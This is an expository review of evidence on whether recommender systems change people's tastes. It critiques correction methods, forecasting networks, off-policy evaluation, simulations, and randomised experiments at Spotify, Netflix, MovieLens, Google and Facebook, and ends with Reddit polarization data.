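Sinha and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 for all their real datasets rather than estimating it, because a value of 1 separates the observed ratings from the corrected ones most clearly. This is reasonable for ranking items by how much the recommender probably affected them, but it can't show how large the effect was. A platform could estimate $\alpha$ by withholding recommendations from a random group of users and seeing how many of the same ratings appear anyway.

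### Does the correction find real recommenders?

Sinha and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 simulated users and 100 items. A recommender of the kind they assume ran for ten rounds, and users accepted some of its top ten suggestions in each round. The method identified the recommended items well, and its overall score rose with the true strength of the recommender.

For real data, the score is the share of ratings that the method flags as affected by a recommender.

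| Dataset | Score |
|---|---|
| Jester (jokes), two releases | 5% and 4% |
| MusicLab, download counts hidden | 11% |
| MusicLab, download counts shown | 15% |
| Fine Foods | 12% |
| Wine Ratings | 16% |
| BeerAdvocate | 22% |
| Netflix | 27% |
| MovieLens, three releases | 28%, 30% and 38% |

The two MusicLab rows are the most useful check. In the MusicLab experiment, people listened to songs and chose which to download, and only some of them could see how often others had downloaded each song. The score is higher for people who could see the counts, as it should be. But the method also flags 11% of ratings from people who could not see them, so a score of 11% may mean very little.

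Sinha and colleagues say Jester had no recommender, so they take its low scores as confirmation. However, they cite a paper about a recommendation algorithm as the source of the Jester data, so some of the jokes people rated may have been recommended to them.

Sinha and colleagues were surprised that the beer and wine sites scored higher than Fine Foods. They suggest that drinkers may judge by common features, such as a wine's age or a beer's strength. If so, the method counts shared taste as a recommender's effect, and it could be doing the same with films. For example, Indian films on Netflix tended to have high scores, which Sinha and colleagues expected because immigrants might use the recommender to find films from home. But people who like Indian films would rate several of them highly even without a recommender.

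Netflix's lower score compared with MovieLens is also hard to interpret. Sinha and colleagues think Netflix's recommender matched people's real tastes better, but the recommender might instead have had less influence on what people watched.

Even a perfect correction would not measure preference change, because the true ratings in the model never change. If Ruth gives five stars to a jazz album that the site recommended, the method is designed to remove her rating, whether or not the album changed her taste.

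### Predicting tastes under a new recommender

Carroll and colleagues model how preferences change by giving each user a hidden internal state. This state includes her current preferences and anything else that affects how those preferences will change, such as what she expects to see. Her next state depends on her current state and the slate of recommendations she sees. The service observes only the slates and her choices.

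They assume that the analyst already knows the choice model that links preferences to choices, because it would otherwise be too difficult to infer preferences and learn how they change at the same time. Then they train a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It reads a user's slates and choices so far and gives a probability to each set of preferences she might have at the next step. The choice model converts these probabilities into a prediction of what she will pick:

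$$P(x_{t+1}\mid \text{history}, s_{t+1})=\sum_{u}P(x_{t+1}\mid u,s_{t+1})\;P(u\mid \text{history}),$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the next slate and $x_{t+1}$ her choice from it. For example, the network might think there is a 60% chance that Ruth still prefers folk and a 40% chance that she now prefers jazz. If a folk lover would pick jazz from the next page 27% of the time and a jazz lover 73% of the time, the predicted chance of jazz is 0.6 × 27% + 0.4 × 73%, or about 45%. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices in the log.

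To predict the effect of a new policy, the analyst lets that policy pick Ruth's next slate and uses the network to simulate Ruth's choice. The analyst adds the slate and the choice to Ruth's history, and the policy picks another slate based on the longer history. Repeating this many times and averaging the results gives a forecast of Ruth's preferences that takes the feedback loop into account.

This forecast starts from Ruth's current preferences, after the recommender has had months to influence her. It can't show what her preferences would be now if the service had used a different policy since January, which an analyst needs to know to measure the change so far. Carroll and colleagues propose a separate procedure for that. One network uses Ruth's later choices to estimate her preferences in January, and another simulates her preferences from then on under the alternative policy.

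Reconstructing an alternative past is harder than predicting the future. The procedure recovers only Ruth's initial preferences, not the rest of her internal state, so it loses information about how she was likely to change. The reconstruction is also harder to check. A company can test a forecast by releasing the new recommender to some users, but nobody can observe how Ruth's preferences would have changed if she had used a different recommender in the spring.

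### Results with 10,000 simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the approach on 10,000 simulated sequences of ten choices each, using 7,500 for training and the rest for validation. In the simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and a user values an item more the closer it is to her preference. Most users' preferences start near 130°. Over time, users adopt preferences that they expect their feed to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences.

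Users are especially predictable near 80° and even more so near 270°. Predictable users are easier to please, so a recommender that plans ahead has an incentive to move everyone towards 270°. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built in this incentive, and they say that not every real service will have it.

They compared a myopic recommender, which maximises engagement with the next item, with a long-horizon one, which maximises it over the whole sequence. They also trained versions with a penalty for moving users' preferences away from two reference points: their initial preferences and the preferences they would have had with a random recommender. The table shows the total value users get from the items they chose over the sequence. The first column of figures measures that value by their preferences at the time, and the next two measure it by the reference points.

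| Recommender | Preferences at the time (engagement) | Initial preferences | Preferences with a random recommender | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by changing users' preferences until they enjoyed things that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The penalty largely prevented this. It also reduced engagement by about 30% relative to the unpenalized long-horizon recommender, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

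These figures use the simulated users' true preferences. A company would have only the network's estimates, and it would probably train its recommender on the network's predictions instead of experimenting on real people. The next table compares true and estimated sums for the long-horizon recommenders.

| Long-horizon recommender | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the users, no penalty | 6.33 | 8.91 |
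| Trained on the users, with penalty | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Trained on predictions, no penalty | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained on predictions, with penalty | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The estimates are correctly much higher for the two penalised recommenders than for the two unpenalised ones, which might be enough for a company deciding what not to release. They get the order of the two penalised recommenders wrong, though the difference is small. More seriously, they understate the harm from the unpenalised recommenders, and one estimate is more than twice the true value. For the recommender in the first row, the value of users' choices under the preferences they would have had with a random recommender was −1.09, but the network's estimate was +2.05. The errors are largest for the recommenders that change people most, probably because they move users to parts of the circle that were rare in the training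 data.

### What the simulation had that a real log may lack

The simulated log came from unusually varied policies. For half of the sequences, the recommender picked at random from 72 slates, each concentrated on one kind of content. For the other half, it showed an even mix of all content 80% of the time and one of the concentrated slates otherwise. As Carroll and colleagues describe them, neither policy took the user into account. The log was therefore effectively a randomised experiment, without self-selection or hidden confounders.

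A real log may have hidden confounders, and it may contain hardly any jazz lovers who were recommended folk for a month. The network would have to extrapolate to predict how such users would respond. As with the urn and fixed-taste worlds, good predictions for ordinary users would not show that the extrapolation was right.

The network also had the correct choice model. When Carroll and colleagues gave it a somewhat inaccurate one, it still estimated preferences well, but its estimates got worse as the inaccuracy grew. The researchers point out that a wrong choice model tends to predict choices less accurately, so a company could use its own log to improve the model.

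That check can't detect every mistake because, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, several different beliefs about a user's preferences may predict exactly the same choices. In their simulation, the mathematical form they chose for these beliefs happened to lead the network to good estimates, but it may not do so with real users.

Simulated users also had to pick an item from every slate and could not leave the service. If real users quit when they dislike where a recommender is leading them, a forecast that assumes they stay will overstate how much the recommender can change people's preferences.

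### Reweighting logged users

Off-policy evaluation can avoid modelling how tastes change. In its simplest form, called importance weighting, the analyst looks for logged users who happened to get the kind of pages the new policy would have shown them, and counts them more heavily. If the old policy is $\pi$ and the new one is $\pi'$, the estimated average outcome under the new policy is

$$\hat V(\pi')=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi'(s_{it}\mid h_{it})}{\pi(s_{it}\mid h_{it})}\right)Y_i.$$

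Here $s_{it}$ is the page that user $i$ saw at step $t$, $h_{it}$ is her history before it, and $Y_i$ is a later outcome, such as her choice from a common test page. If the stored propensities are correct and there is overlap, the estimate is right on average, whether people come to like jazz more, like it less or don't change.

The weights multiply over time, a drawback this method shares with marginal structural models. Suppose a service flips a coin each day to decide whether a user gets a jazz page or a folk page, and the company wants to know what would happen if 90% of pages were jazz. Every jazz page multiplies a user's weight by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and every folk page multiplies it by 0.2. Under the new policy, a typical user would get 27 jazz pages in 30 days. With coin flips, only about four users in a million get that many. The estimate for a month would depend almost entirely on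 those few users.

The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted users who would give about the same precision, and it roughly equals the number of users divided by their average squared weight. In this example, the average squared weight is (1.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 1.64 after one day and 1.64³⁰, or about 2.8 million, after thirty days. The table gives the effective sample size for a log of one million users.

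| Jazz pages under the new policy | 1 day | 10 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 990,000 | 905,000 | 742,000 |
| 60% | 962,000 | 676,000 | 308,000 |
| 70% | 862,000 | 227,000 | 12,000 |
| 90% | 610,000 | 7,100 | fewer than 1 |

Real services choose between far more than two pages, so their weights usually grow faster. An analyst can cap the largest weights, but this pulls the estimate towards what happened under the old policy. She could also weight only by the last week's pages, but that assumes earlier pages have no lasting effect, which is what she wants to find out.

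Off-policy evaluation can therefore replace a new trial if the service stored accurate propensities, the log already contains a good measure of preference, and the new policy is similar to the old one over the whole period. Raising the share of jazz pages from 50% to 55% for a month would be a small enough change, but replacing the recommender with one that plans months ahead would not. The small changes that importance weighting can evaluate are also the least likely to affect users' tastes much.

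The formula also treats each user separately. If a company gives everybody a new recommender, it will retrain that recommender on their new choices, which may change Ruth's pages in ways that the old log can't reproduce.

An effective sample size of less than one is an obvious warning that importance weighting has failed, whereas Carroll and colleagues' network will produce a forecast for any policy, however different from those in the log. Analysts can combine the two approaches by using a model for the main prediction and weights to correct its errors on logged users. This often makes estimates more precise, but if hardly any logged users had a month like the one being evaluated, the estimate still comes mostly from the model.

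### Simulated users whose tastes never change

Simulations can show how a log would look if users followed a particular rule, since the researcher knows everyone's true preferences. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, gave each of 1,000 users a fixed favourite genre, represented as a point on a line. The value of item $i$ to user $j$ is its quality minus the distance between its genre and her favourite:

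$$U(j,i)=q_i-|p_j-g_i|.$$

Users have only a rough idea of an item's quality and genre before they choose it. In each of 100 rounds, every user picks one new item, and the recommender gives them information such as how many other people have consumed each item.

Most users' favourite genres are near the middle of the line, so items there become popular, and users take popularity as a sign of quality. A user whose favourite genre is at 6 gets a utility of 100 from an item of quality 100 in that genre, but 101 from an item of quality 107 at 0, the middle of the line. If the recommender leads her to expect such high quality in the middle, she will choose items there even though her favourite genre is still at 6.

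In the simulations, users with unusual tastes consumed items much closer to the mainstream when they received recommendations based on past consumption than when they received none. The variety within each person's consumption hardly changed on average, because it rose for users with unusual tastes and fell for those with common ones. Nobody's preferences changed, but an analyst who inferred preferences from consumption would conclude that the recommender had made unusual users' tastes more mainstream.

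The result also depends on the information the recommender gives users. When it revealed items' true genres, users stayed closer to their favourites than they did with no recommender, but when it revealed only true quality, they ranged more widely. The users and their fixed tastes were the same in both cases, so whether they appear to narrow or broaden depends on the information they get.

Anwar and colleagues describe similar convergence in a 2018 simulation by Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt. The simulated users chose items by combining the recommender's ranking with their own signals of value, and what they consumed overlapped more over time.

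### How the choice rule can produce narrowing

Largely the same researchers drew opposite conclusions about individual diversity from two simulations. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated two years of shopping on Amazon. The average Gini coefficient at the end was 11% to 35% lower, depending on the recommender, when users relied completely on recommendations than when they never used them. They concluded that the feedback loop broadens what individuals buy.

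Four months later, in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi and colleagues called such gains illusory because everyone's consumption became less even over time. Users chose by almost the same rules in both simulations. The main difference was that the later one compared users with themselves at an earlier date instead of with users who had no recommendations.

The rules themselves probably account for some of the narrowing over time. When a simulated user chooses without the recommender, the value of item $i$ to her is

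$$V_{ui}=c_u+G_u\log(1+s_i)+\frac{\lambda}{1+s_i}+\text{noise},$$

where $s_i$ is the item's popularity, $G_u$ is the Gini coefficient of her own past consumption, $c_u$ is her average number of interactions, and $\lambda$ sets a bonus for rare items. Because $c_u$ is the same for every item, it has no effect on which one she picks. Nothing else in the formula represents a liking for particular items, so her tastes matter only through the list of candidates she considers.

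The formula makes popularity matter more to users whose consumption is more uneven. In the simplest version of the rule, without the rarity bonus or the noise, a user with a Gini of 0.2 picks an item with 1,000 past plays about 2.5 times as often as an item with 10. A user with a Gini of 0.6 picks it 15 times as often. Repeatedly choosing popular items can raise a user's Gini, so the rule contains a feedback loop even without a recommender.

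The Gini coefficient can also rise because a history gets longer. Suppose a listener always gives half of her plays to one artist and a tenth to each of five others. After two plays her Gini is 0, whichever artists she picked. After thousands of plays it is about 0.33, though her tastes haven't changed. If Barlacchi and colleagues calculated the coefficient from each user's whole history to date, as their definition suggests, some of the rise they found may be due to longer histories.

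They note that Zeng and colleagues found in 2020 that switching between standard models of choice significantly changes a simulation's predictions about diversity. Readers can also easily mistake what a simulation measures. The subtitle of Coppolillo and colleagues' *Algorithmic Drift* (2024) refers to effects on user preferences, while Barlacchi and colleagues say the paper focuses on drift in patterns of behaviour.

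### Models in which people drift

Other researchers assume that recommendations change tastes. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a summary of research at Facebook, assumes that users become slightly keener on recommended items that suit them and slightly less keen on those that don't. The recommender learns from their reactions and offers more of what they liked.

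Under this assumption, preferences never settle at a moderate level. In the simulations, a user's chance of liking an item rises towards 1 if she was inclined to like it at the start and falls towards 0 if she was not. The change is greater the more the recommender favours its highest-scoring items over random choices.

Bhagat and colleagues also report an experiment in which a large video service showed fewer videos with borderline nudity to people who had consistently seen a lot of them. Overall engagement rose by 2%. This suggests that the service had been showing these people more such videos than was good for engagement. It does not show that their tastes had changed, since they may never have wanted so many.

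Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, work out how fast such drift could be. They represent a user's preferences $p_t$ and an item $q$ as arrows of length 1. Her liking for the item is $p_t^{T}q$, which ranges from −1 to 1. After she consumes it, her preferences become

$$p_{t+1}\;\propto\;p_t+\eta\,(p_t^{T}q)\,q.$$

She moves towards items she likes and away from items she dislikes, and $\eta$ sets the speed. If the service keeps recommending the same item, the angle $\theta_t$ between the two arrows follows a simple rule:

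$$\tan\theta_t=\frac{\tan\theta_0}{(1+\eta)^t}.$$

The table shows what happens with $\eta$ at 0.1 when the service repeatedly recommends jazz to two listeners who feel almost neutral about it.

| Jazz recommendations | Listener who slightly likes jazz | Listener who slightly dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| 30 | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| 50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

In this model, a recommender can earn high ratings just by finding one item the user slightly likes and repeating it until she loves it. Dean and Morgenstern therefore also design a recommender to keep preferences roughly unchanged. Given the user's initial preferences and a sufficiently varied catalogue, it can mix items so that their effects on her preferences nearly cancel out. They also give conditions under which a service can recover those initial preferences from her reactions, even though each recommendation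 slightly changes her preferences.

These conclusions depend on people's preferences moving towards what they already like. Dean and Morgenstern note evidence that people quickly get bored with very similar content, which would have the opposite effect. If jazz fans tire of jazz after thirty tracks in a row, a policy that should create devoted fans under this model would drive listeners away.

Simulated users can also be used to test the methods that analysts apply to logs. Carroll and colleagues tested their network only on users whose preferences could change, so their results do not show how often it would report a change in users whose preferences had stayed the same. A researcher could check this by giving the network a log of simulated users with fixed tastes, like those of Anwar and colleagues, interacting with an ordinary personalised recommender. If the network reported that those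 users had become more mainstream, a similar finding from a real log would be no evidence that anyone's tastes had changed.

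## How do log-based estimates compare with randomised experiments on consumption?

Spotify, Netflix and MovieLens have randomised what they recommend to real users, so their experiments avoid the self-selection that weakens studies of the same services' logs. But most of the outcomes are plays and viewings recorded while the recommendations were on screen.

### Personalised podcasts on Spotify

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment Spotify ran in April 2019 on 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks, everyone's home page had a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top. For about half of the users, chosen at random, a neural network picked the podcasts based on each user's music listening and demographic details. The rest saw the ten podcasts most popular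 among users of their gender, age group and country.

| Effect of personalising the shelf | Podcast streams | Variety within a user | Variety across users |
|---|---|---|---|
| All streams | +28.90% | −11.51% | +5.96% |
| Streams from the home page | +55.75% | −17.70% | +14.04% |
| Streams from elsewhere in the app | +10.47% | −3.31% | no significant change |

The measure of variety within a user is Shannon entropy,

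$$-\sum_c s_c \ln s_c,$$

where $s_c$ is the share of her streams in category $c$, such as comedy or true crime. If everything she plays is comedy, her score is 0. If she divides her streams evenly between two categories, it is 0.69.

Few people streamed enough podcasts for the fall in variety to be much evidence about their tastes. Even in the personalised group, users streamed about 0.1 podcasts on average, so more than nine in ten streamed none. A podcast can have several category tags, and Spotify divides each stream evenly among them. Someone who plays one podcast with two tags therefore gets the same variety score, 0.69, as someone who plays one comedy and one true-crime podcast. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the fall in variety comes from the network recommending podcasts with fewer tags.

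The fall also depends on whom the analyst counts. The −11.51% estimate covers only people who streamed something, and personalisation affected who did. If people who streamed nothing get a score of 0, personalisation raised average variety by 21.16%. Holtz and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast with either shelf, and again found a fall of about 11%. Nobody can observe who these people are, so even though the shelf was randomised, the estimate has to assume that users of the same age, gender and account age are comparable, which is a weaker set of controls than most log studies use.

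The rise in variety across users is easier to explain. In the control group, women of the same age group and country all saw the same ten podcasts, whereas in the personalised group the podcasts varied from user to user. Away from the home page, where the experiment changed nothing, the across-user score rose only from 0.769 to 0.772.

Unlike the earlier Spotify log study, the experiment rules out the possibility that people turned to personalised recommendations because they wanted more of the same. But both groups received recommendations, so the experiment does not show whether recommendations narrow listening compared with having none.

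Streams from searches, libraries and other parts of the app rose by 10.47%, and Holtz and colleagues suggest that personalised recommendations may therefore affect users' preferences. A simpler possible explanation is that people just kept listening to podcasts they had discovered on the shelf. Spotify hid the shelf as soon as a user streamed or followed any podcast, so these listeners had to find later episodes some other way, often through search or the library, and those plays counted as organic.

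### Fewer superstars on Netflix

Netflix periodically withholds its latest improvements from a small share of subscribers. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyses one such test, which covered 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days between February and April 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it stood at the start. The treatment group got every update Netflix released during the test, including changes to the model's structure, its input data and the weight it gave to actions such as plays and thumbs-up ratings.

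They divided titles by number of plays into superstars (the top 5%), the long tail (the bottom 50%) and the middle tail in between. The updates moved recommendations, and then viewing, from superstars to the middle tail, with little change in the long tail. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which measures concentration by adding up the squares of all titles' shares, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays.

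People also watched slightly more. Viewing hours rose by 0.37%, plays by 0.62% and the number of different titles each person played by 1.2%. The number of days on which people watched something rose by 0.21%. Aridor and colleagues compare this last figure with an estimate from the Netflix choice model that going back to the recommender of ten years ago would reduce such days by 4%. The increase from two months of updates was about a twentieth the size of that reduction.

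Their explanation is popularity bias. A recommender learns from past plays, so it has the most data on popular titles and tends to recommend them when its predictions are uncertain. In their model, when a user's favourite is a less popular title, the recommender identifies it with some probability and otherwise recommends the superstar. Better technology raises that probability. In an invented example with 1,000 viewers and one title of each kind, the update raises the chance of identifying a middle-tail fan from 50% to 60% and a long-tail fan from 10% to 15%.

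| | Superstar | Middle tail | Long tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers whose favourite it is | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Viewers who get it as a recommendation, before | 790 | 200 | 10 |
| Viewers who get it as a recommendation, after | 745 | 240 | 15 |

The index for recommendations falls from 0.66 to 0.61. The middle tail gains most because the old system missed many of its fans. The superstar's fans already got what they wanted, and the long tail has too few fans and too little data.

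The experimental results fit this account but do not rule out others, because Netflix tested all of the updates together, and some of them changed which user actions the recommender learned from. Giving more weight to thumbs-up ratings, for example, might favour less popular titles even if the recommender got no better at predicting users' tastes.

In the invented example, nobody's favourite changes. Concentration across titles can fall simply because the recommender serves existing tastes better, and it can stay the same while tastes change a great deal. If a thousand folk fans and a thousand jazz fans swapped favourite genres, each genre could keep the same share of plays. In the podcast experiment, personalisation spread streams more evenly across the 1,000 most popular podcasts, reducing their Gini coefficient from 0.692 to 0.642, even though the variety within each listener's streams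 appeared to fall.

The baseline in the Netflix experiment is the previous version of the recommender, so the experiment can't show whether recommendations concentrate viewing on hits more than a plain catalogue would.

### Films people expect to like on MovieLens

A person may choose differently after a recommendation because she has learned something about the item. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tested this on MovieLens by asking people about films they had not seen. They sorted each participant's 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings into groups of three with similar predictions. From each group, they randomly assigned one film to a control set, one to a set they would only ask about, and one to a set they would ask about and could also recommend.

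For about six months in 2021, participants who visited the site received a survey on ten films. It showed each film's title and poster, and asked what rating they expected to give the film and how sure they were. It did not show the site's prediction, so it reminded people that a film existed without recommending it.

The main analysis covers 1,006 people. The table shows how many films they watched from groups in which at least one film had appeared in a survey or recommendation. MovieLens does not stream films, so the researchers inferred viewing from ratings. A stricter measure also used people's reports of when they had watched each film.

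| Measure of viewing | Control | Survey only | Survey and recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| Stricter measure | 1.2% | 1.4% | 3.2% |

Merely mentioning a film had some effect, and recommending it had a much larger one. Part of the gap may come from people watching one film instead of another. Suppose someone always watches one film a week, and a recommended film replaces one from the control set. The recommended set gains a viewing and the control set loses one, which changes the difference between them by two viewings even though she watches no more than usual.

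Participants were more likely to watch films that they expected to like and were sure about. On average, a recommendation did not change how sure they were or bring their expected rating closer to the site's prediction, but it had a small effect on people who had been unsure. For the least certain, the estimates imply that a recommendation reduced uncertainty by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and moved the expected rating about 0.06 stars towards the prediction. The true effects may be larger, because people who watched a film straight away because it was recommended never answered the second survey about it.

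Recommendations also led people to look for information. The chance of visiting a film's details page was 1.2% for control films and 4.5 percentage points higher for recommended ones. Asking people about a film did not change that chance. A later version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2024), reports that the information in recommendations influences viewing more than the reminder they provide, particularly for less experienced users.

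This is experimental evidence that recommendations can change choices by changing what people know. Watching a film also seems to make people more certain about similar films, though the researchers did not randomise what people watched. Data on expectations would help separate this kind of learning from a change of taste, and *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes how to collect such data alongside ordinary ratings.

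The experiment doesn't confirm or refute the earlier finding that consumption narrowed less among MovieLens users who followed recommendations than among those who ignored them. It randomised films within each person's list, so it had no group without recommendations.

### What is left when everyone gets the same system

An ordinary A/B test compares people who are looking at different pages. To find out what they have learned, a company can afterwards give both groups the same system and check whether they still behave differently. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google used this post-period method in search advertising to measure "ads blindness", a fall in people's tendency to interact with ads, and its opposite, "ads sightedness".

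Suppose a search engine shows one random group few ads and another group many for several months, then shows both groups the same number.

| Clicks per 100 ads shown | Group that had few ads | Group that had many ads |
|---|---|---|
| During the test | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Afterwards | 5.0 | 4.7 |

During the test, the group shown many ads clicks less often, partly because the extra ads are worse. That part of the difference disappears once both groups see similar ads. The remaining gap of 0.3 clicks reflects a change in people's behaviour that lasted after the test. According to the blog post *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), this research led Google to halve the advertising it showed on mobile devices, because showing fewer ads earned less at first but more in the long run.

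In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), Hohnhold and colleagues say that much of their method would also work for other long-term changes in behaviour. For a recommender, it comes closer to measuring preference change than an ordinary A/B test does, because a preference concerns what people choose when they have the same options. But the remaining difference could have several other causes:

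- A recommender that remembers past plays will keep showing more jazz to a group that played more of it during the test.
- People may have learned how good the recommendations are. Someone who has stopped looking at ads for shoes may like shoes as much as ever.
- They may have saved albums or followed podcasts that they now return to out of convenience, or they may have run out of good westerns to watch.
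- The test may have driven some people away, so that the two groups no longer contain similar people.

A gap between the groups can also close even when the recommendations changed preferences. The new taste may fade during the months of measurement, or the other group may acquire it once they get the same recommendations.

Waiting for people to learn also takes time. Moloco, an advertising technology company, describes an alternative that starts a new group on the same treatment at regular intervals. On any given day, the groups differ only in how long they have had the treatment. A recommender's memory would still be a problem, because the older groups would have longer histories.

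Holtz and colleagues followed both groups in Spotify's podcast test from 3 May to 17 July 2019, roughly a post-treatment period, when both saw almost the same number of podcast recommendations on their home pages. The differences between the groups in streams and in both kinds of variety shrank quickly, and some disappeared. The same happened with organic streams. Holtz and colleagues conclude that two weeks of personalised recommendations did not change long-term listening.

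That is the best evidence here on whether an effect lasts, and it counts against a durable change of taste, but it is limited. The test exposed people to ten podcasts for two weeks, while worries about recommenders usually concern years of use. Spotify also removed the shelf for a while, then gave everyone the personalised version in late May, lower on the page. People saw far fewer podcasts for part of this time, which would make small lasting differences hard to detect, and the control group had a chance to catch up.

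### Can adjustment recover the experimental answer?

Researchers can use a randomised experiment to check how accurate an observational estimate would have been. They keep the people who received the treatment, replace the random control group with people who happened not to receive it, and try to adjust for the differences between the two groups. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, did this for links shared on Facebook.

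In the experiment, Facebook randomly prevented a small percentage of users from seeing in their feeds that a friend had shared a link. People who saw that a friend had shared a link shared it themselves 0.130% of the time, compared with 0.019% of those from whom Facebook hid it, so seeing it made sharing 6.8 times as likely. The researchers then estimated the same ratio using 677 million observations of people who had missed the link for reasons unrelated to the experiment.

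| What the analysis adjusts for | Estimated ratio | Too high by |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.5 | 320% |
| Age and gender | 22.4 | 231% |
| Also account details and general activity | 20.0 | 195% |
| Also past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 11.6 | 71% |
| Age, gender and past sharing from the *same* website | 8.9 | 31% |
| All of the above | 7.4 | 10% |

Adjusting for one well-chosen measure of past behaviour brought the log-based estimate closer to the experimental one than adjusting for thousands of loosely related measures did. Someone who has often shared a newspaper's articles is more likely to have friends who share them, and more likely to share the next one whether or not those friends do. When the adjustment included all the measures, the estimate was no longer statistically distinguishable from the experimental one.

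This success depended on people having a relevant history. For the 20% of websites that were least popular before the study, all the adjustments left a similar and substantial bias. Eckles and Bakshy therefore warn against assuming that adjustment works for new behaviours. A change of taste is often a new behaviour. When Ruth starts listening to jazz after years of folk, the most useful variable, past jazz listening, is zero for her and for nearly everyone like her.

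The evidence from advertising is more discouraging. *Close Enough?* (2022) uses 663 large experiments at Facebook to test whether the data that advertising platforms normally record are enough to correct for how they choose who sees ads. It tries two methods. The first groups people by their estimated probability of seeing an ad, then compares those who saw it with those who didn't within each group. The second, double machine learning, uses flexible models, including deep neural networks, to predict both who sees an ad and who responds.

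The outcome is lift, the percentage by which a campaign increases an action such as a purchase. At three stages from noticing a product to buying it, the median lifts were 83%, 58% and 24% with double machine learning, and 173%, 176% and 64% with the grouping method. These estimates differ too much for both methods to be accurate. *Close Enough?* concludes that double machine learning does better, but that neither method could reliably estimate a campaign's effect, even with rich data on users.

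The two studies probably differ in part because Facebook's advertising system targets people who are about to act. Somebody who looked at tents this morning may see an ad for tents this afternoon, and her general history from the past six months would not predict that. Past sharing of a newspaper's articles more reliably predicts who will see and share its next one.

### How far these errors carry over to recommenders

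Recommenders resemble both cases because they rely on long-term interests, as with newspapers, and respond to what someone did a few minutes ago, as with tents. An analyst with stored logging propensities has an advantage over both Facebook studies, which estimated people's chances of exposure from user data. An outside researcher with only a list of plays is worse off than either study.

The same percentage error also matters more when the true effect is small. An estimate that is 10% too high does little harm when the true ratio is 6.8. But Netflix's updates raised the number of different titles people played by only 1.2%, a ratio of 1.012. Overestimating that ratio by 10% would suggest a rise of about 11%. The small differences that some log studies find between followers and ignorers, such as the one on Taobao, could easily be errors of this size.

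Neither Facebook comparison followed people to see whether their tastes changed, so the errors indicate how well adjustment estimates an immediate response. Lasting effects are probably harder to estimate, since selection can happen again at every visit. A music service that ran the randomised jazz study with common test pages could check this directly. The analyst would replace the random control group with ordinary listeners who happened to see little jazz, adjust for their histories, and see whether the estimated effect on choices from the test pages stayed the same.

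## Do viewing logs show recommenders changing political attitudes?

Viewing logs do not record political attitudes, and someone may watch a politician because she dislikes him. Researchers therefore have to ask people about their attitudes or infer them from behaviour, and a measure based on behaviour needs separate evidence that it reflects attitudes.

Waller and Anderson (2020), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, built such a measure for Reddit, a site made up of discussion forums. They placed the 10,006 largest forums in an abstract space where forums with similar commenters are close together. To get a left-right scale, they averaged the direction from r/democrats to r/Conservative with the directions between nine similar pairs.

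Among forums that state a political affiliation, the scores correlated at 0.92 with the side each forum claimed. For forums about particular cities, the correlation with the local Republican margin in the 2016 presidential election was only 0.39. Both checks concern forums, and Waller and Anderson emphasise that the scores do not describe individuals. The record of activity is the same whether someone joins r/Conservative to argue with conservatives or because they agree with them.

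### Turnover and personal change on Reddit

A site can become more extreme because its mix of users changes, much as film ratings on Amazon shifted when different people submitted them. Waller and Anderson examined how much this happened on Reddit, using 5.1 billion comments from 2005 to 2018. They measured polarization as the average distance, in standard deviations, between a political comment's forum and the middle of the left-right scale. It stayed between 1.08 and 1.28 from 2012 to the end of 2015, then climbed to 1.86 in November 2016, the month of the election. The whole increase came from the right, where the average distance rose from 2.12 to 3.55 in a year, while it barely changed on the left.

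They then grouped users by the year of their first political comment. The rise in 2016 was 2.17 times as large as it would have been if that year's newcomers had matched the 2015 average. The newcomers' more extreme positions therefore account for about 54% of the rise, although they wrote only 38% of the political comments.

Existing users account for the other 46%, so changes in individual users may have mattered too. Waller and Anderson compared users with themselves twelve months earlier and counted those who had moved at least one standard deviation towards an extreme. The share was 1.9% to 3.3% before 2016 and 11.3% at the peak. Users who had joined in different years moved at the same time, and how long they had been active made no difference. This suggests that they were responding to the election rather than to a gradual effect of using Reddit.

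These data don't cleanly separate turnover from personal change. A "newcomer" is anyone making a first political comment, so someone who spent five years in gaming forums before joining r/The_Donald counts as turnover, even if his views changed a great deal. So does someone who opens a second account. The average for existing users can also rise without anyone's views changing, because the most extreme users start commenting more.

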